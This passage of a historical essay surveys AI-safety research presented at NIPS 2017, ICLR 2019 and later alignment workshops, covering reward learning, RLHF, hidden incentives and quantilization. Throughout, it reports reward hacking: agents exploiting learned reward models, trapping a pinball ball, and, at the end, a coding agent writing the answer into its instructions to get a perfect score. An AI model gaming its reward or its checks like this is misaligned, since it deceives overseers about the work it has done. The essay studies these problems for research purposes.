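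The method also makes the robot avoid good surprises. If the unfamiliar square held what the paper calls "a giant pot of gold", the table would look the same and the robot would take the same detour. The group expected the robot would have to ask the designer in such cases. *Risk Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, a later project building on the method and an "active" successor, has the robot update its beliefs about the true reward as it meets new batches of test data.

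NIPS published the reviews, which show how people outside the group received the idea. All three reviewers of *Inverse Reward Design* thought the problem interesting, and one called it "highly relevant" to the NIPS audience. None objected to alignment as a subject, and their complaints were about the execution. The first reviewer recommended acceptance but wanted to see the method on a real task with a reward from a real person. The second found the derivation too confusing to tell whether the mathematics was right, but suspected that the trouble was mostly notation and raised their score after the authors' reply. The third asked whether the method could do without one of its standard assumptions about how the robot chooses routes, and complained that the draft had no clear definition of reward hacking. This was more than a year after "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", so the term had not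 spread as far as its users might have thought.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

Inverse reward design still requires someone to write a reward function that works in training, and for many tasks nobody knows how. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the example of a robot that scrambles eggs, where the reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings. A person may also be unable to demonstrate a task by controlling a robot with many joints and an inhuman shape, but can often recognise good behaviour.

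The team came from OpenAI and DeepMind and included Shane Legg, from the 2015 panel, and Dario Amodei. Their system runs three processes at once. An agent acts in its environment and learns by RL to maximise a predicted reward. A person watches pairs of clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better clip, calls a tie, or says they can't compare the two. A neural network, the reward model, adjusts its predictions to fit the person's choices, and the agent trains on the new predictions.

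If $\hat r$ is the predicted reward at each moment and $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ are the two clips, the model predicts that the person will prefer the first with probability

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

where $o_t$ is what the agent observes and $a_t$ is what it does. Only the difference between the two totals matters. Equal totals give 50 percent, a lead of 1 gives about 73 percent and a lead of 3 about 95 percent. Chess ratings work on the same principle, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting who will win. Training makes the observed choices as probable as possible under the formula, by minimising

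$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,\mu)} \mu(1)\log \hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] + \mu(2)\log \hat P[\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1]$$

where the sum covers both terms. $\mu$ puts all its weight on the clip the person chose, or half on each for a tie.

Christiano and colleagues adjusted this approach to assume that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, because people sometimes click the wrong option even when the choice is obvious. They also trained several reward models and asked people about the clips on which the models disagreed most, though choosing clips this way made the results worse on some tasks.

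Rating everything an agent did would take a person hundreds or thousands of hours, but here people judged less than 1 percent of its experience. The judges were contractors who had read a description of one or two sentences and took three to five seconds per pair. They judged 700 pairs for each of eight simulated robot tasks, which is 35 to 60 minutes of work at that rate. Across the robot tasks and the Atari games, the experiments with human judges took between 30 minutes and five hours each. With this feedback, the agent learned most of the tasks without access to the real reward or score. On some tasks it did better than an agent trained on the real one, perhaps because people gave credit for partial progress that the official reward ignored.

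The team also taught behaviours that had no official reward. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip, and an agent in a driving game learned to keep pace with the traffic, each from about an hour of feedback. The backflip is better evidence for the method because there was no existing score to recover.

Developers later applied the same idea to language models and called it reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two written answers instead of two clips, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model trains against it. OpenAI trained ChatGPT this way. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Anca Dragan described the change from the robotics side, saying that researchers had assumed a reward function "falls from the sky", then began learning it from people, and then "RLHF happened for language models as well". Of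 all the work on long-term safety at NIPS 2017, this idea had the largest practical effect. But a reward model learns what people choose, and when answers are long or technical they may choose one that only looks right, so scalable oversight is still an open problem.

### One person, many tasks

In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) tried to narrow down the many reward functions that fit the same behaviour by having the agent watch one person do many tasks. They split the person's reward into a known part specific to each task, such as parking the car, and an unknown part $\theta_*$ that stays the same across tasks, such as not blocking in the neighbours' cars.

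An agent that can choose the tasks finds $\theta_*$ quickly. Suppose a state is worth an unknown amount between −1 and 1 to the person. The agent sets a task where the person can stay in that state, with an added task reward of −0.5, or leave for a state worth 0. If the person stays, the unknown value is at least 0.5, and if they leave, it is at most 0.5. Each choice can halve the remaining range, and one demonstration can do this for every state at once. After ten demonstrations, the range is about 0.002 wide. Reaching an accuracy of $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $\log(1/\epsilon)$ demonstrations, however many states there are.

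Amin and colleagues also considered an agent that cannot choose its tasks, since real agents rarely can, and that gets a demonstration only when its plan is bad enough to surprise the person. The agent tracks the region of reward functions that are still possible and acts on the one at the centre. Each mistake shows that the true reward function lies on one side of a line through the centre, so the agent can discard the other side. With $d$ unknown numbers in the reward function, the agent makes at most on the order of $d^2\log(d/\epsilon)$ mistakes, even if an adversary picks the tasks. No algorithm can guarantee fewer than the order of $d\log(1/\epsilon)$.

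This agent may never learn what the person values. If every day brings the same task, it can keep copying the first demonstration without finding out why the person acted that way. The number of mistakes it makes is limited, but they can come at any time. An agent could behave well for years and then make its next mistake on the first unfamiliar task, which is a worry if one mistake can be catastrophic. The results are theoretical, and they assume a person who demonstrates the best behaviour and notices when the agent falls short.

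### The Aligned AI workshop

The workshop took place on Saturday 9 December, the last day of the conference. Three of its five organisers, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Jacob Steinhardt and David Duvenaud, had also organised Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild the year before. David Krueger and Dragan joined them. The 2016 workshop was presented as reliability engineering, but the 2017 one had alignment in its title. *Aligned Artificial Intelligence* asked how to design systems "aligned with the values and goals of society at large", and called for answers as AI grew more capable.

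Many of the speakers already worked on such questions. Paul Christiano and Jan Leike talked about learning from people, and Satinder Singh, a co-author of the repeated IRL paper, talked about when an agent should ask about side effects. Owain Evans spoke on predicting the judgements people would reach after careful thought. The day ended with a half-hour discussion of open problems in alignment. The programme is weaker evidence than the oral that the field was going mainstream, but it shows that there was now enough alignment work to fill a day.

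Hadrien Hendrikx gave the first talk after the opening remarks, extending safe interruptibility to several agents that learn side by side. Earlier work had shown how to keep interruptions from distorting what a single agent learns. That may not be enough for two self-driving cars in the same lane. If the passenger in the front car often brakes by hand, that car can learn as though the braking had never happened. But the car behind has to slow down each time, and since it wasn't interrupted itself, it learns from the delay as it would from any other experience. It might then act in ways that keep the front car's passenger from braking. One remedy is for agents to detect each other's interruptions and leave those moments out of their training.

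Ian Goodfellow, known for his research on adversarial examples, approached alignment from security. In his talk, "Adversarial Robustness for Aligned AI", he argued that an optimiser can find adversarial examples for its own reward function. Security researchers usually imagine an attacker creating such examples, but an agent training against a learned reward model can find them without one. The agent tries things and repeats whatever scores highly, so if the reward model mistakenly gives some strange behaviour a high score, training pushes the agent towards it.

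This is a problem for both of the main approaches at the conference. A robot using inverse reward design is careful where it is uncertain, but an adversarial example can make a model confident and wrong. The classifier that mistook lava for the target is a mild case, and that error arose without anyone searching for one. In the preference experiments, Christiano and colleagues found that agents could exploit weaknesses in the reward model, and that fresh human comparisons during training prevented this. Their remedy depends on people seeing the bad behaviour and recognising it as bad.

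*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an article from the research organisation FAR AI, makes a similar argument. It compares several alignment methods by how able the main system is to exploit the model that supervises it, and how much training rewards it for doing so. It subjectively rates the overall risk as high for learning from a reward model, because exploiting the supervisor raises the system's score, and as low to medium for imitating people, because the system has little to gain from exploiting anything. The article adds that the "adversary" need not be clever, since the ordinary procedure for adjusting a network's weights may be enough. It also agrees that human correction during training only partly helps.

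Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, compared reward functions with incomplete contracts, the economists' term for agreements that leave some situations uncovered because the parties couldn't foresee them or couldn't describe them in a way a court could check. People exploit these gaps much as RL agents do. For example, if a bank pays its staff for every account they open, they may open accounts that customers didn't ask for.

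Contracts work fairly well because the people who sign them share customs and common sense that they never write down. A cleaner whose contract doesn't mention vases will still walk around them, and if there is a dispute, a court can ask what the parties would reasonably have expected. A robot has only the reward function. Inverse reward design partly makes up for this by interpreting the function in light of the situations its writer had in mind, as a court might interpret a contract. But the robot still lacks customs and common sense, so it treats the lava and the pot of gold alike.

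## The Safe ML workshop at ICLR 2019: bringing two research communities together

About 100 of the conference's 2,600 participants (ICLR, 2026) attended the Safe ML workshop in New Orleans on 6 May 2019. ICLR had previously put all its workshop papers in a single track, and that year it hosted workshops on separate topics for the first time. Krakovna was one of the workshop's eight organisers and moderated one of its two panels, so her report is least reliable on whether the workshop succeeded.

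Krakovna wrote that one of the workshop's main goals was to bring together researchers working on near-term and long-term safety. The list of reviewers on the SafeML workshop site reflects this goal. They include Solon Barocas, who works on fairness, Nicholas Carlini, who works on attacks against machine learning models, and Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, who work on alignment.

### Specification, robustness and assurance

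The organisers grouped safety problems by what a designer has to get right, which let them leave aside how far off each problem was. ICLR's *Safe Machine Learning*, the workshop's abstract, credits the scheme to a 2018 article by Pedro Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind. It has three headings:

- Specification means defining the system's purpose. One problem here is side effects, such as the cleaning robot's broken vase.
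- Robustness means designing the system to withstand disturbances. One problem is adaptation, as when a program that learned to predict car crashes from summer data first meets snowy roads.
- Assurance means monitoring, understanding and controlling the system before and during its operation. One problem is interruptibility, as with the box-carrying robot that might learn to stay indoors.

Each heading also covers work from the other community. Fairness comes under specification, next to reward hacking, which makes sense. A hiring program that learns from a company's past decisions will copy the prejudices of the people who made them. Its designers wanted good candidates but gave it data in which "good" meant "hired before", the same kind of mismatch as in the boat-racing game. Privacy and interruptibility, which are paired under assurance, are less closely related, and it is harder to see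 what a specialist in one would learn from the other.

### Do the two kinds of work compete?

Krakovna had argued for this kind of alliance the year before. She often heard from machine learning researchers and journalists that worrying about superintelligence distracted people from real problems such as biased algorithms and unemployment. In *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, Krakovna (2018) considered three resources that the two sides might compete for.

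She conceded the point about media attention. Most articles about advanced AI were alarmist, and their caricature had led some researchers to dismiss the risks. She would have been happy for journalists to stop writing about superintelligence and cover present systems instead.

Krakovna saw no conflict over funding. Much of the money for long-term safety came from donors with a particular interest in it, such as Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. These donors were unlikely to pay for work unrelated to advanced AI, so their grants did not reduce the money available for research on bias. She described the two budgets as "two growing pies that don't overlap very much".

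Long-term safety was still so small a field that it had drawn little talent away from other work. It also attracted different people, since someone who cares most about social justice will probably choose to work on algorithmic bias, and someone who cares most about the distant future on superintelligence.

The funding argument is good as long as the donors really are that particular. The argument about talent gets weaker as the field grows. Krakovna also left out space on the programme, which conferences ration directly. ICLR (2026) had room at its venue for only 40 of the 135 proposed workshops, so a safety workshop that gets a room keeps another workshop out. A joint event like Safe ML partly avoids this problem because both groups share a room.

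Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, objected to the division between "near-term" and "long-term", and cited Krakovna's post as one place it appears. They argued that the terms conflate four separate questions: how advanced the AI systems are, how far into the future their effects reach, how certain those effects are, and how extreme. Each is a matter of degree, and the answers can vary independently. For example, the AI programs of 2020, which relied on large amounts of data, might change people's expectations of privacy for generations. A field divided into near-term and long-term camps could easily overlook such a long-term effect of present technology.

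Prunkl and Whittlestone also thought the labels made people misread each other. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni had argued against Nick Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument didn't depend on superhuman AI coming soon. In Prunkl and Whittlestone's view, the actual disagreement between Etzioni and Bostrom was about whether work on the problem was important and feasible now.

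Both sides of this dispute wanted less hostility. Krakovna told two camps that they were natural allies, while Prunkl and Whittlestone doubted that there were two camps. The workshop's figures give some support to that doubt.

### Thirty-five papers

Krakovna classed 5 of the workshop's 35 accepted papers as long-term safety or value alignment and the other 30 as near-term. Of the 30, 14 dealt with adversarial examples, 5 with interpretability, 3 with safe RL, 3 with other kinds of robustness, 2 with fairness, 2 with verification and 1 with privacy. But one of the five long-term papers is also about RL agents avoiding disasters, and its small grid worlds are no more futuristic than the settings of most RL research. Another proposes a way to regulate AI companies that a government could have tried in 2019.

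Krakovna attributed the large share of papers on adversarial examples to the submissions, since half of the near-term ones were on that subject. The proportion among accepted near-term papers was similar, at 14 out of 30, or 47 percent. She gave no matching figure for long-term submissions, so the five acceptances could mean that few people submitted such work or that reviewers rejected much of it. Either way, 30 of the 35 papers accepted at a workshop meant to bring two communities together came from the near-term one.

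### Hidden incentives: the robot that wakes its owner

One of the five was *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, by Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues. Krakovna explained it with the example of a household robot that has to predict whether its owner will want coffee. The robot can improve its predictions by learning the owner's habits, or by waking her early in the morning, when the answer is easy to predict. Nothing in the task rules out the second method.

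Distributional shift, one of the five "concrete problems", usually has an outside cause, but here the system itself causes it. Many learning algorithms never exploit this opportunity because they fit each prediction to the current data and ignore how it affects later data. The incentive exists but is hidden from the learner. Krueger and colleagues worried that an apparently harmless change to the training method could reveal it.

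The change they studied was meta-learning, in which an outer program tunes the learning process of an inner one. In population-based training, many learners train in parallel. At regular intervals, the outer program replaces the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth and slightly alters every learner's settings, such as how fast it learns.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, a later version of the work, tested this with a game that an agent plays against its own past. At every step it cooperates or defects. Cooperating costs half a point now and brings a full point at the next step, so the reward is

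$$R_t = \mathbf{1}[a_{t-1} = \text{cooperate}] - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[a_t = \text{cooperate}] - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per step, and one that always defects gets −0.5. But the researchers set the discount factor to zero, which means that the agent should care only about the present step and therefore defect. Cooperation is the bad behaviour in this test. It corresponds to waking the owner, a small cost now that makes the future easier.

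Without meta-learning, the basic agents almost always defected, as intended. With population-based training and a large population, they often cooperated. The outer program ranks learners by their latest reward, which is 0 for a steady cooperator and −0.5 for a steady defector, so it copies the cooperators. This can happen even when it compares learners after every step, because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step and is already receiving the benefit. For a similar reason, Q-learning sometimes failed even without meta-learning, and in three of five runs it kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time.

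The remedy, context swapping, moves the learners among copies of the environment. If the robots changed households every day, a robot that disturbed its owner's sleep would only help the next robot. In the game, context swapping brought cooperation down to nearly its original level, although cooperation could still reach 20 percent with small populations and very frequent comparisons.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. Showing users an article made them more interested in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw visited less. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. Context swapping did not work well here, so Krakovna's statement that the paper shows how to avoid the behaviour holds for the simple tests but not for the more realistic one. The news site is still a toy, and its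 designers programmed users to change in response to what they saw, so it shows what a real recommender could do but not how often real recommenders do it.

### Quantilization: optimising only so far

In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) tested quantilization, an idea from Jessica Taylor for limiting reward hacking. An agent that looks for the highest possible score will find any loophole in the reward function, while an agent that copies people avoids this but won't do better than they do. A quantilizer is a compromise between the two. It takes a base distribution, such as the range of things people do when they demonstrate the task, ranks these by the stated reward, and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. With $q = 1$ it imitates the demonstrators, and as $q$ approaches zero it picks the highest-scoring thing that any of them did.

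The safety guarantee comes from the random choice. If people take action $a$ with probability $D(a)$, the quantilizer takes it with probability $Q_q(a) \le D(a)/q$, because keeping only a fraction $q$ of the distribution can multiply the share of what remains by at most $1/q$. Now let $c(a)$ be the harm that an action does and the stated reward misses, where $c(a)$ is never negative. Then

$$\sum_a Q_q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

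so the expected harm is at most $1/q$ times what it would be if the agent just imitated people.

With $q = 0.1$, the limit is ten times the base level. Suppose one demonstration in 1,000 does 100 points of damage and the rest do none, an average of 0.1 per demonstration. In the worst case, the harmful demonstration also has the highest stated reward. The quantilizer then picks it once in 100 tries, for an average damage of 1, while a maximiser picks it every time and does 100 points of damage. The guarantee holds even if nobody knows which action is harmful. But if the demonstrators do a lot of harm on average, the limit is also high.

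It also requires a limit on how much good the stated reward can leave out. A human cleaner may do useful things that nobody thought to reward, like watering the plants, and the fastest tenth of demonstrations may be the ones where the cleaner didn't water them. Carey proved that if the missing part of the reward can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, only plain imitation has any guarantee.

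Carey then changed the rewards in three standard test environments so that the stated reward differed from the true one.

| Environment | Stated reward | True aim | What the RL agent did | Quantilizers compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, a car between two hills | Being far to the right | Finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper, a simulated hopping robot | Leaning forward | Travel far and stay up | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better at $q = 0.01$, about the same at larger $q$ |
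| Video Pinball | Game score | Score well without trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | Somewhat worse |

The quantilizers got more true reward than the RL agent in all three tasks. Krakovna reported that they also beat imitation in all three, but they beat it only in Hopper. The paper's abstract probably misled her, since it says quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks".

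Video Pinball was the only environment where the theory gave a guarantee, so the method should have done best there. Carey noted that the programs learned from a limited sample of human play and only approximated a true quantilizer. In Video Pinball, a smaller $q$ didn't reliably raise even the stated score, which suggests that the network had learned little about what distinguished the better games. The experiments therefore demonstrate reward hacking reasonably well but give only weak evidence that quantilization remedies it.

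### Traps, unfamiliar levels and private regulators

Vanessa Kosoy's paper is about traps, mistakes from which an agent can never recover. An agent that learns only by trial and error will eventually fall into one. Kosoy's algorithm lets an outside adviser make some decisions, and she proved that its average regret per step, the reward it loses compared with the best possible policy, shrinks towards zero. An adviser who knows the traps can also prevent the first accident, which intrinsic fear could not.

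Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) asked whether an agent that has learned to avoid disasters in some places will avoid them in new ones. Standard agents did not do so reliably, even after performing almost perfectly on 1,000 training grids. Combining several networks reduced the number of disasters, and so did training a classifier to recognise and block dangerous actions, but neither eliminated them. OATML (2019), the Oxford research group behind the paper, then tried the video game CoinRun, where averaging five agents did not significantly help. A jump in the game can take about five steps to end in lava, and the group suspected that averaging made the agent's choices inconsistent from one step to the next. Disagreement among the five agents did help predict an accident a few steps ahead.

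Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed regulatory markets, in which a government would require AI companies to buy regulation from private firms and would oversee those firms itself. Clark and Hadfield expected private regulators to keep up with the technology better and to work across borders. The danger is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator, so a lot depends on how well the government oversees the regulators. Hadfield was still developing a similar idea in 2026. *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that she called at the workshop for independent organisations to verify that AI systems meet safety standards.

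### The talks and the panels

Each of the three headings had an invited talk. Dylan Hadfield-Menell gave the one on specification and framed the value alignment problem in terms of inverse reinforcement learning.

On robustness, Ian Goodfellow wanted researchers to stop concentrating on attackers who change each pixel of an image by a tiny amount. This assumption simplifies the mathematics, but a real attacker can use a completely different picture. He also argued for dynamic defences, which change while the system is in use, because an attacker who finds one mistake in a fixed model can exploit it again and again.

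On assurance, Cynthia Rudin argued that interpretable models don't have to be less accurate. If she is right, especially about practical applications, Yann LeCun's 2015 reason for preferring other routes to robustness mostly no longer applies.

The panel on overlaps concluded that progress in interpretability would help with every safety problem. It also discussed the link Goodfellow drew in 2017 between reward hacking and adversarial examples. Beomsu Kim's talk also linked two of the headings, explaining why training a network against adversarial examples makes it easier to see which parts of an input the network responds to.

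But the panel also heard a warning that similar problems may need different solutions, and that a near-term fix may not be general enough to help with value alignment. For example, researchers can defend an image classifier against adversarial examples by training it on altered pictures, because they know that an altered picture of a cat is still a cat. A reward model for a very capable agent, however, may have to judge plans that no person can evaluate, in which case there are no correct labels to train it on. This limits Krakovna's 2018 case for cooperation, which named adversarial examples as a problem both sides share.

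The panel on priorities asked for more realistic attacks, better cybersecurity, and more input from social scientists on definitions of fairness. For value alignment, it suggested richer test environments, such as having an agent build something new in Minecraft without touching what was already there.

### Later gatherings

In 2021 ICLR hosted a workshop for researchers in machine learning, computer security and AI safety. The organisers of the ML Safety workshop at NeurIPS 2022 said that, to their knowledge, it was the first at a top machine learning conference to emphasise and openly discuss existential risk. They offered $100,000 in prizes, half of it for papers that explained how their work related to that risk. Their claim to be first is plausible if read narrowly. The Aligned AI workshop of 2017 had covered much of the same research, but its organisers wrote about society's values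 and didn't mention extinction.

Since then, some of the larger safety meetings have taken place alongside the conferences rather than within them. One series is FAR AI's Alignment Workshop. Good Ventures records that Open Philanthropy recommended $166,500 for the workshop before NeurIPS 2023, which fits Krakovna's account of who funds long-term safety work. *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) reports that more than 150 researchers attended the workshop held the day before ICLR in April 2025. *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) gives a figure of more than 300 for the one just before NeurIPS that December. The conferences have also included informal safety meet-ups in their own programmes, and Tamirisa and Bharathi's *ML Safety Social* puts attendance at the 2023 and 2024 meet-ups at 150 to 300.

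The series went to London in March 2026, where more than 200 people attended. Krakovna was on the *London Alignment Workshop* programme committee and gave a short talk on detecting scheming. The event was off the record by default, so a report like hers from 2019 would have needed the speakers' permission. At the machine learning conferences, workshops on safety now compete for space with workshops on many other subjects. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 of 454 valid workshop proposals for December 2026, including one on the safety and security of AI agents, one on language model security and several on interpretability.

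Nearly 200 people attended the most recent Alignment Workshop, held in Seoul on 6 July 2026 alongside the International Conference on Machine Learning. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) recounts that Hadfield-Menell, who was on the opening panel, had asked a coding agent to improve the instructions for a small planning program, and the agent got a perfect score by writing the answer into the instructions. He said that he and the safety field had been slow to take this kind of problem seriously.
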